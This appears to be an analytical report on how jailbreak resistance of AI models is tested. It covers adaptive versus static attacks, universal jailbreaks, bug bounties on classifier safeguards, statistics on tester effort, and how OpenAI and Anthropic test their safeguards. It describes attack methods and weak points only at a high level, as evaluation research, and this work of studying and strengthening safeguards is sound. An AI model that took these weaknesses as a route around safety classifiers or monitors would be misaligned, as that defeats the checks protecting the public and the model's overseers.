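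| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation (46,956 attempts per model) | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search, adapting to replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Static obfuscation looks even weaker in this table than it was, because Franco made six such attempts on each request and counted them separately. It is fairer to compare how many requests each method got answered. On Fable 5, obfuscation got answers to at most 17 of the 7,826 requests, while tree search got answers to 393.

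Franco takes this as decisive evidence that adaptive attacks beat static ones. They clearly beat the static attacks in this study, but adaptation may not be the main reason. About half of the tree search's successes on Fable 5 came in the first of at most three rounds, when the attacker had probably learned little or nothing from refusals. Persuasion, which uses no feedback, did almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1. Much of the advantage may come from having a model write a new prompt for each request.

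The tree search was also far from a determined attack. It used three rounds and a fairly small attacker model, while a skilled team can spend days working out how the safeguards behave. So the study covers low-effort adaptive attacks.

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's finding that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks. Franco counted single harmful answers, each obtained with its own attack, and most were in areas that FAR.AI didn't test. Tree search got Fable 5 to answer only 4 cybersecurity requests (0.6%), compared with 10.2% in child safety and 7.3% in the category that includes misinformation. Anthropic's extra classifiers cover a narrow range of topics, which probably explains much of the difference. Franco's study has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons.

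Part of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 came from replying less often. In the persuasion and tree-search tests, Fable 5 replied to 56.1% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91.0%. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. He concludes that Fable 5 is not much harder to break by search once it replies. For judging safeguards, though, the lower figure of 5.0%, which counts all attempts, seems fairer, since safeguards are partly meant to block replies.

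The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because they depend on how many judges must agree. Across persuasion and tree search together, Fable 5's rate was 2.7% when four of the five judges had to agree, but it would be 4.5% if one were enough and 0.8% if all five had to agree. Nobody has checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco also notes that the study doesn't model the output filters and monitoring that a deployed product may have, so real attackers might succeed less often.

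### The argument from known attacks

People often reason that a model which resisted the known attacks will resist real attackers. Written out in full, the argument looks something like this:

1. The model resisted the attacks in the test.
2. Those attacks were a fair sample of the attacks people know about.
3. Real attackers will use attacks of the same kind.
4. Real attackers won't try much harder or longer than the testers did.
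5. Therefore, real attackers will nearly always fail.

Whether a model "resisted" depends on what the testers counted. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in its test, but an attack that fell short of the 75% threshold could still have produced several dangerous answers. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered one of the plain cyber requests without a jailbreak.

FAR.AI's sample fairly represents combinations of its 67 techniques. A thousand random draws will probably reveal a common weakness, but they can miss a rare one and can't include a technique outside the collection. Refusals may also depend more on the familiar form of a request than on its content. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting known harmful requests in styles borrowed from the humanities while keeping their aims the same.

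The argument's weakest assumption is that real attackers will use the same kind of attack. Developers read the same papers and forums as everyone else, so they have had the best chance to fix the attacks in a public collection. An attacker who notices that these fail will try something else. Resistance to a fixed set therefore partly measures how well the developer prepared for that set.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences against which automated, single-message attacks had reported success rates below 10%. Human red-teamers, who could hold a whole conversation with the model, succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench's harmful requests. The humans could adapt and also had more turns, and the headline comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. The defences are also two years old, and today's layered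 products may be much harder to break.

Newer results show the same pattern, though less dramatically. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak on Opus 4.8 in any domain, while Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 11.4% of cybersecurity requests. The comparison is rough because the tree search used different requests and a lower bar for success. AISI's red-teamers also jailbroke Fable 5 on single cyber questions, while FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreak on that model. However, FAR.AI tested later, and Anthropic may have fixed the weakness by then.

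There isn't much reason to expect attackers to stop when testers do. Testers have a budget and a publication date, but an attacker who fails can try again the next day. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic said in November 2026 that tests with single prompts may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

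A more modest version of the argument is quite good. If a model resists a large and varied set of known attacks, it will probably resist people who copy known attacks and give up when they fail, and they may well be most of the people who try to misuse it. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. With abusive messages or simple scams, the damage depends on how many people succeed, so stopping casual attackers prevents most of it, but a single determined attacker could be all it takes to cause harm with a biological weapon.

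The modest version may also become less reassuring with time, because it depends on people with little skill not adapting their attacks, and software can increasingly do that for them. Franco, for example, ran an adaptive attacker on local hardware using open-weight models and a public tool.

### What undirected tests are good for

Undirected tests are cheap enough to run often. FAR.AI's random search cost a few thousand dollars in fees for each of the two models whose safeguards it broke, and much of the work is automatic once the attacks and judges exist. Adaptive attacks quickly become expensive. Franco abandoned repeated refinement against Fable 5.1 because of the cost, even though the attacker model was free.

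They are also repeatable, so testers can see what changed between versions of a model. Ten of FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks were universal in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more. Since the attacks were the same, the change must have come from xAI's side. It's harder to attribute Fable 5.1's poor result on persuasion to its developer, because Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then. He considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Human red teams have the same problem to a greater degree, since their members learn and get replaced.

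Comparing companies requires a common test for the same reason. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers mostly reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic choice of safety benchmarks. Outside testing didn't always help, because the British institute had published results for five models without naming them. Kaiyom and colleagues therefore ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models. A skilled team couldn't give 24 models equal attention, and with practice it would be better at attacking the last than the first.

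The best argument for undirected tests is that if random combinations of public techniques get a model to answer most of the dangerous requests in a domain, there is no need to debate how skilled or patient attackers are. Errors by the automated judges are unlikely to explain such a failure. FAR.AI's judges rarely counted a failed attack as a success, and they would have to make that mistake dozens of times on one attack to create a false universal jailbreak. Even if the answers were inaccurate, the safeguards failed to stop the model from giving them.

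A set of attacks loses value as developers learn to block it. Stanford AIMS Lab now lists its HarmBench data as saturated, meaning the test no longer separates the best models. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted version of its report so they could fix the weaknesses, and it plans to revise its attacks over time. If Grok or Gemini does much better on the original 1,500 attacks next year, FAR.AI will need new ones to tell whether the safeguards improved generally or only against attacks the developers had already seen.

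## Measuring how hard the testers tried

If testers find no working attack (a null result), either the safeguards are strong or the testers were weak, and the result alone doesn't show which. This is the elicitation problem. Elicitation effort is the time, skill, tools, money and access that testers use to try to get the forbidden behaviour out of a model. The more of it they put in, the more informative a null result is.

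Red-teamers in Anthropic's bounty programme sent about 569,000 queries to one version of its classifiers, and none of their jailbreaks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight target questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote to *Constitutional Classifiers++* that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty result alone made the system look more robust than it was, probably because the red-teamers were less skilled or less well equipped than the outside experts.

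A successful attack is less ambiguous than a failed one, because it proves that a weakness exists no matter who found it. Effort still matters, since a weakness that took a specialist a month to find is less worrying than one that a novice found in an afternoon.

### What each unit of effort leaves out

Testers measure effort in several units, none of which captures everything that makes an attacker effective. AISI mostly reports expert hours, the hours skilled red-teamers need to find a working attack. The count starts with the test, so it leaves out what the tester already knew. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its own expert to develop a similar attack. Davies, whose team had been attacking models for two years when he gave his talk, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said they were working on better ones.

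Bounty programmes can add up the hours of everyone who takes part. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's production classifiers, based on usage logs divided into five-minute blocks. If every block containing a query counts, the estimate leaves out planning away from the keyboard and includes hours when a script was left running overnight. The logs contained about 198,000 attempts, or roughly one every half-minute, so software probably sent many of them. Pooled hours also combine the work of very different people, such as the professional red-teamers, university professors and motivated newcomers who took part in the original *Constitutional Classifiers* test.

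Red-teamers in these programmes also report how long each successful attack took to develop. These times may be hard to compare, because one person may count only the final stretch of work and another all the time spent thinking about the problem. A bigger weakness is that the times come only from people who succeeded. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the production classifiers reported 30 hours of work, but the whole group spent 1,736 hours to find that one vulnerability.

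Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of any system they tested, at 30 hours. But it had only one find, while the oldest system had 13 and so had many more chances of a quick one. They accept that such times depend heavily on the amount of red-teaming, so they use finds per thousand queries as their main measure.

Queries are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure how skilled the attacks were. On Grok 4.5, for example, FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks were about 12 times as likely to be universal as its random ones. Anthropic's count includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who only wanted free access to a model. This would also exclude a red-teamer whose attacks the classifiers almost never detected.

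Small numbers of finds also make rates hard to compare. The rate fell nearly fourfold, from 13 finds in 695,000 queries on the oldest system to one in 198,000 on the production system. But at the old rate, red-teamers would have made only about 3.7 finds in 198,000 queries on average, and they would have made one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The newer system may well be stronger, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

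A dollar measure of effort could in principle combine labour, tools and model fees. FAR.AI's figures include only the fees, so a price cut by the developer would make the same attack look easier even if the safeguards hadn't changed.

Test conditions also affect how much testers can achieve per hour or query. Anthropic gave its red-teamers sample questions with the grading rubrics, and later free access through a special version of the model. Real attackers get no such help, and they risk losing their accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests a way to account for bans without interrupting the test. Red-teamers keep their accounts but are told when they would have been banned, and each of these bans adds time to their recorded total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. For example, if an attack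 took 10 hours and would have led to six bans, and each new account took five hours to get, the adjusted time would be 40 hours.

### Finding an attack and using it again

A universal jailbreak can take a lot of effort to find but very little to reuse. *An Example Safety Case* counts a method as universal only if applying it to a new question is automatic or takes a person trivial effort, so someone who has one doesn't need the skill of the person who found it.

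Suppose a method takes 40 hours to find and two minutes to apply. Someone with 100 questions will spend about 43 hours in total, nearly all of it on the search. If 50 people share the search, each needs only about four hours for 100 questions. Expert hours therefore measure the first attacker's effort and can greatly overstate how much later attackers need.

AISI compared two models, one that took 10 minutes to break and another that took over seven hours, but these times measure different kinds of work. The testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known attack, and the seven hours developing a new one. It is still good news that the second model required a new attack, presumably because the known ones failed. But once somebody has developed that attack, the next person may also need only minutes to break the model.

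Testers often have to adapt an existing method before they can reuse it. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent its five days on Fable 5 adapting a method it already had. A team starting from nothing might have needed much more time, and a team given the finished method much less.

How long an attack stays reusable depends on the developer. *An Example Safety Case* describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it has learned about. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price drops to what a novice might pay. If a working jailbreak is for sale, its price matters more to most attackers than the hours someone spent finding it. AISI notes that developers can't patch jailbreaks in models with downloadable weights, so a working method stays useful for as long as people use the model.

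Attacks that work on only one request, like those from Franco's tree search, can't be reused, so an attacker with 100 questions would have to run 100 searches.

### What a null result supports

A null result can't prove that no attack exists, but it can put a limit on how easy attacks are to find. Suppose that a tester has the same chance λ of finding an attack in every hour, however long the search has already lasted. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−λT). The highest value of λ that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%:

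e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, the testers would have found something at least 95% of the time if the true rate were higher than 3/T.

For 1,000 hours without a find, the upper limit is 0.003 finds per hour. A similar attacker who works for 40 hours could then succeed with a probability of up to 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If 100 such people tried independently, about 11 of them might succeed. This is a ceiling, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the ceiling to 1% for a 40-hour attempt would take about 12,000 hours without a find, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person.

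Testers spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's production classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation, a 40-hour attempt by someone as skilled as the average participant would succeed at most 7% of the time. The calculation doesn't cover more skilled people, such as the outside experts who broke the earlier version.

The same rule works for attacks instead of hours. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 random attacks, so with 95% confidence, no more than 0.3% of such attacks are universal on either model. The techniques can form more than 100 million attacks, so a rate of 0.3% would mean more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. At that rate, another 1,000 random attacks would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

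The limit for the 500 expert-guided attacks is 0.6%, which is higher only because there were fewer attacks. But this null result may be the more reassuring one. If expert guidance helped as much on these two models as it did on Grok 4.5, fewer than about 0.05% of random attacks would be universal. Nobody knows whether it did, because neither kind of attack worked on them.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is harder to interpret. FAR.AI wrote in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for the two stronger models "below an estimated $14,000". This could easily mean that it had spent that much without success. If $14,200 were total spending, the rule of three would put the lower limit on the average cost of finding one at a third of that, about $4,700.

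According to the technical report by Timm and colleagues, the reported minimum cost of $14,200 already includes the rule of three, so dividing by three again would be a mistake. However, the figure doesn't vary as their formula implies. Screening candidates first should make the search far cheaper on a model that resists almost everything, but the minimum is the same with or without screening, and for models with different prices. FAR.AI may have applied the same limit to all of them.

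Even if $14,200 is right, it is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone with $1,000 to spend would succeed about 7% of the time. An individual could also afford $14,200. *An Example Safety Case* defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

### What a single success supports

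Testers often report only the time it took to find one attack. If the chance of success is constant over time, search times follow an exponential distribution, so they vary widely. A search that takes 100 hours on average will sometimes succeed within three hours and sometimes take more than 300.

If a tester finds one attack after seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time runs from about 2 to 277 hours. A tester would have a 2.5% chance of finding an attack within seven hours if the average were 277 hours, and a 2.5% chance of needing seven hours or more if it were 1.9 hours. In general, the interval runs from the observed time divided by 3.69 to the observed time divided by 0.0253.

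A comparison of two such times is even less certain. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, but even if two models were equally hard to break, the ratio between their search times would fall outside the range from 1/39 to 39 in one comparison out of 20. The true ratio between AISI's two models could therefore be anywhere from about 1 (42 ÷ 39) to about 1,600 (42 × 39), so the times alone barely rule out that the models were equally hard to break. Better evidence of a difference is that a public attack broke one model, while breaking the other required a new attack.

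A small difference between two single jailbreak times doesn't show that one set of safeguards is stronger. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, AISI's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The interval for the average time is about 1.6 to 237 hours, almost the same as for a single time of seven hours.

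A few more successful searches would make the estimate much more precise. Red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's older classifiers and reported taking 27 hours on average. Four independent searches with that average would narrow the interval to about 12 to 99 hours. However, this average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so the true average for someone starting a search must be higher, possibly much higher. A sound estimate would require several testers to search independently, and would have to include the hours of those who gave up.

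### When the chance of success isn't constant

All of these calculations assume that an attacker who has failed for 100 hours is no closer to success than one who has just started. This is nearly true of FAR.AI's random search, which draws each attack independently of earlier results. It is much less true of people, who learn how a classifier reacts, build tools, and combine attacks that partly worked.

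Suppose instead that the chance of success per hour rises in proportion to the hours a person has already spent on the target. The next table compares three groups that each spent 1,000 hours without finding an attack. For each group, it gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a similar person would succeed in 40 hours.

| How the testers spent 1,000 hours | If the hourly chance is constant | If the hourly chance rises with experience |
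|---|---|---|
| One person for 1,000 hours | 11% | 0.5% |
| 25 people for 40 hours each | 11% | 11% |
| 100 people for 10 hours each | 11% | 38% |

If attackers learn as they work, a hundred testers who each stop after 10 hours provide little evidence about what one of them could do in 40, because none of them reached the later hours, when success is more likely. This also assumes that everyone is equally skilled. If the testers are amateurs and the attacker is an expert, even 38% may be too low.

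The middle row is the same under both assumptions because those testers did exactly what the attacker would do. If 25 people of similar skill each try for 40 hours and fail, the limit is 11% however their chances change from hour to hour. The number of full-length attempts is therefore a better measure than the total hours. Anthropic's 1,736 hours could have included at most 43 attempts of 40 hours, and probably far fewer, since some participants must have given up early. One of the universal jailbreaks in its earlier tests took 100 hours to find, and at most 17 people could have worked that long within the 1,736 hours.

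The chance of success per hour can also fall. A tester who has run out of good ideas may learn less from another 500 hours than a newcomer does in the first hour, so a large group has an advantage if its members think differently. Groups that share their results can also build on each other's partial successes. A bounty whose participants work separately doesn't measure this.

Requests differ in difficulty as well. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an automated attacker broke a model's safeguards in fewer than ten rounds for most requests, but the hardest took 926. The attacker succeeds on the easy requests first, so its success rate per round drops as the search goes on. A tester who stopped after 20 rounds would have recorded the hardest requests as safe, although the attacker eventually got answers to all of them.

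*An Example Safety Case* proposes checking the constant-rate assumption instead of relying on it. For each red-teamer, developers would plot the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. They would score each answer from 0 to 1 relative to the unprotected baseline. A long flat stretch followed by a steep rise would suggest that the red-teamer had found a reusable method, while steady growth would suggest a separate effort for each request. Developers would then combine the curves and extrapolate to real attackers. The extrapolation still relies on some untested assumptions, especially if attackers might work for longer than any red-teamer did.

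### Newer measures of effort

Several recent proposals combine effort and success in one number. *TRACE*, a 2026 method for testing models in longer conversations, divides the average effort per request by the share of requests on which the attack worked. If an attacker spends an average of 20 queries on each request and succeeds on 10% of them, each success takes 200 queries. *TRACE* then divides this by the effort per success on the same model without the defence. If the undefended model takes two queries per success, the defence multiplies the effort per success by 100.

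This measure includes failed attempts, unlike self-reported discovery times. Comparing against an undefended model may also cancel out some of the effect of the tester's skill, because a better attacker would do better on both models. But the measure becomes infinite when no attack works, so testers still need something like the rule of three. It also averages over requests, so it doesn't distinguish one attack that works on everything from many that each work once.

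The metric in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) assigns lower scores to attacks that need more steps and zero to attacks that fail. Testers choose how steeply the score falls. Lowering the score for extra steps makes sense for casual attackers, who may give up after a few refusals. But a dangerous answer is as useful to a determined attacker on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, so a steep drop in the score would make the safeguards look better than they are.

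Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort by the number of computing operations an attack uses. They borrow from computer security, where experts judge a system by its "work factor", the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. They plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation per request, and use the plot to find how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests.

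Counting operations shows differences in effort that counting steps misses. On the model Qwen2.5 7B, an attack that used ready-made templates reached 50% success after about 23 trillion operations per request. An attack that used the model's weights to optimise its text needed about 400 trillion, because it tested 128 candidate texts at each step. Comparing success rates after ten steps, 94% and 73%, shows that the templates worked more often, but not that they reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the operations.

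The computation needed for an attack to succeed also depends on which attack the tester uses. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version given extra safety training. An attacker model that rewrote its prompts after each failure needed about 43% more computation to reach 50% success on the retrained version. The weight-based attack reached 50% only on the retrained version, so the extra training seems to have made the model harder to break with the first attack but easier with the second.

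Computation is a fairer unit than queries for comparing automated attacks, but it doesn't measure a red-teamer's experience. All the models in the study were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters. Calculating how much computation an attack uses requires the model's size, which outside testers usually don't know for commercial products. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps, the computation it needs is again counted as infinite.

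### How automation changes the price of an hour

Automated attackers make it harder to compare the hours experts needed in different years. An expert in 2024 might have typed each attempt by hand, while one in 2026 can have software try thousands of variations and then review the most promising. If better tools double what an expert can do in an hour, safeguards that have become twice as strong will take the same number of hours to break. Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. AISI's rising attack times may therefore understate how much some safeguards have improved. They would also understate the danger from ordinary attackers if the tools became public.

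Money and labour are also becoming partly interchangeable. FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on its random search of Grok 4.5, which tested 1,000 different attacks. If an expert costs $100 an hour, the same money would pay for about 37 hours of work. Since expert judgement makes each test more productive, an attacker with a modest budget would probably do best with a few hours of expert advice and a lot of automated testing.

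Attackers can also afford some methods that are too expensive for a broad test. FAR.AI compared four models across five domains, and adaptive attacks were too expensive to use for the whole test. Timm and colleagues note that an adaptive search is affordable for a handful of prompts. An attacker who wants one working jailbreak for one model can spend the whole budget on a single search.

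## How developers test their own safeguards

Developers begin with automatic tests that they can easily repeat whenever they change a model, then have people attack it, which is slower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes most of these steps. Anthropic has published the fullest account of bounties.

### From fixed tests to outside testers

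The first tests use fixed sets of requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful. In biology, Astra replied safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests in OpenAI's set, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 97.8% of the harmless ones, down from 98.9%, so the share it wrongly refused doubled to 2.2%. OpenAI would have missed this increase in wrong refusals if it had tested only harmful requests.

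OpenAI also tests its models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that AI attackers wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the cyber prompts and Astra refused 91.5%. On one of the two sets of biology prompts, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. These results probably exaggerate the improvement, because the attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. That is a sensible check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attackers, but the published scores combine the two halves.

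Fixed prompts don't change when a model refuses, so OpenAI also uses AI attackers that hold a conversation and change their approach. Each attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. This is much stricter than averaging the results, because a model that withstands 99% of independent attempts would withstand 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

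OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its classifiers, which need separate tests. A classifier's recall is the share of forbidden exchanges that it catches. A classifier can raise its recall by blocking more exchanges, including harmless ones, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore adjusted each of Anthropic's classifiers until it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They compared the classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. The true share may be higher, because they counted an attack as blocked if the classifier fired at any point, presumably even when the reply had already revealed some forbidden information.

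Red-teamers then attack the model and its other safeguards together. OpenAI's internal red-teamers could often read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which customers can see. They replayed old jailbreaks, varied them systematically, and searched automatically for new ones. One part of this work used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 17 days on 500 of them, counting only the computation needed to run the model under attack. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful attacks on ExploitBench, but the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added mitigations and is still testing them.

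Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards. OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked an attempt, so they could probe weak points more systematically than a customer could. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own search succeeded. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreaks it found before the firms could find them, and the firms may not have been able to see as much as the internal team. The standards may also have differed. OpenAI reported internal jailbreaks that had elicited some help with exploits, whereas a jailbreak from an outside firm counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model still good at the work.

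### Which results can hold up a release

OpenAI based its decision to launch Astra partly on an internal Safeguards Report. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary does not give a score below which OpenAI would have delayed the launch, so outsiders must infer from the company's actions which results matter most.

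SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, published the dates of its tests on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. One early variant, with the biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported its results, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request.

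Variants with the full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so a customer probably wouldn't have got the answers. OpenAI still repaired the inner layer, which suggests that a failure in one layer can require a fix even if the whole system passes. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the model's system card, which also acknowledges that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The model came out on 17 November, eleven days after SecureBio received the updated versions, so repairs like this don't necessarily take long.

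Developers seem more willing to release a model that blocks too much. OpenAI described Astra's extra refusals of harmless biology questions as a slight regression and released the model anyway. Anthropic likewise recorded Fable 5's false positives but launched it with almost all biology blocked, then improved the classifier two months later.

The tests OpenAI explicitly calls "blocking" are alignment evaluations, which it runs before its own staff can use a model. They check what the model does on its own initiative, such as ignoring restrictions, not whether customers can misuse it.

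Monitoring after launch gives developers information that tests can't. OpenAI uses real conversations and cases from its investigators to test its monitors. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. But an attacker with a good enough jailbreak may never trigger the monitors, so a developer that saw no jailbreaks in its logs would still need red-teamers.

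### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic presented its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, after thousands of hours of red-teaming. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's reply. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block. The system resisted attacks well enough to look promising, but it increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, limited its practical use.

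Further testing of this design revealed two general weaknesses. The first classifier could miss a forbidden request scattered through harmless material, and the second could miss a reply in disguised language because it did not process the request. Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the reply together.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, Anthropic first added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. It then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe like the one in Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which uses almost no extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the final version, in which the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier.

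Anthropic ran a bounty on each version with help from HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Participants earned more if their attack got the model to answer more of the eight forbidden questions in enough detail, up to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. In the later rounds, they also had to document how they developed their attacks.

| Version | Queries from red-teamers | Attacks that answered more than five questions | Attacks that answered all eight | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Computing cost (old pair = 100) |
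|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the old pair of classifiers still added 23% to the computing needed to run a model, the production system would add less than 1%. That removes one of the main reasons for a developer not to use such classifiers.

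The production system refuses 0.05% of ordinary queries, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old pair. They compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which gives a fall of nearly nine-tenths, but their own version is the closer comparison. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Its refusal rate is still low. Out of a million ordinary queries, it would refuse 500, compared with 3,800 at the 2025 rate, and some of those 500 may be real attempts at misuse.

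It is less certain how much stronger the newer systems are, because participants found so few attacks in each bounty. They found 8 attacks in about 993,000 queries against the three newer versions, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the old pair. If all four systems were equally hard to break per query, the newer ones would do this well only about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer systems are therefore probably stronger as a group, but there were too few attacks to tell the three apart.

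The rounds also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Before the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Lower pay for partial success may have pushed people towards universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic intended, but it may also have discouraged them from submitting narrower ones. That would reduce the number of recorded finds even if the classifiers hadn't improved. But participants in these rounds also received sample questions and rubrics, which should have made finds more likely.

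The rewards were modest for this kind of work. Even if the one reportable attack on the production system had earned the full $35,000, the group would have made about $20 an hour for its 1,736 hours, and nearly everyone would have earned nothing. A bounty like this may attract curious people with time to spare, but a specialist who can charge by the day has little reason to join. This may partly explain why only experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system.

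Red-teaming also revealed problems unrelated to the classifiers' design. Cunningham and colleagues mention bugs in the surrounding software that worked as jailbreaks, since even a perfect classifier cannot block traffic that never reaches it. A test on stored conversations would have missed these bugs, which is a good reason to attack the complete product as well as its parts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

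OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a lot about their tests but disclose different things. The table compares OpenAI's system card for Astra with Anthropic's paper on its production classifiers. The paper contains Anthropic's most detailed account of a safeguard test, though it isn't a system card and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on its production classifiers |
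|---|---|---|
| Attackers considered | In biology, a novice pursuing a known pathogen, with preparation for an expert pursuing a new one; in cyber, well-resourced groups and smaller operations | People seeking help with weapons, at no particular level of skill |
| Effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the automated attacks; no hours for human testers | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
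| What counts as a successful attack | Unlocking behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model capable; no numerical threshold | Half of an unprotected model's detail, on all eight questions or on more than five |
| Outside testers | Four unnamed private firms for jailbreaks; SecureBio for biology refusals | Bounty participants; thanks to UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, without separate results |

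OpenAI is much more specific than Anthropic about the attackers it has in mind. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI assumes that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single bad answer than about a reusable jailbreak. For cyber attacks, it considers people who spread a project over several accounts and sessions so that each request looks acceptable. It also considers accounts stolen from trusted users. These scenarios show what the safeguards are for. Anthropic's eight questions test knowledge, and the paper doesn't connect them to a particular attacker or plan.

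Anthropic's figures are more useful than OpenAI's for checking a conclusion, because a reader can use the hours and queries to estimate how likely a similar attacker would be to succeed. A reader can't do this for OpenAI's four firms, because the card omits how long they worked and how many people took part. The GPU-hours don't provide this information, since they cover only automated attacks, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts were made in those hours.

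Anthropic is not always this precise. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 gives the overall verdict on the cyber safeguards in words, without a number. Documents from one company can differ as much as documents from different companies.

### The developer's advantages and incentives

A developer's red-teamers can look up why a request failed, while an outside attacker has to guess. So when the internal team fails to break the safeguards, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by someone who sees only the refusals. OpenAI makes this argument about Astra, and it is a good one as long as the team tried hard.

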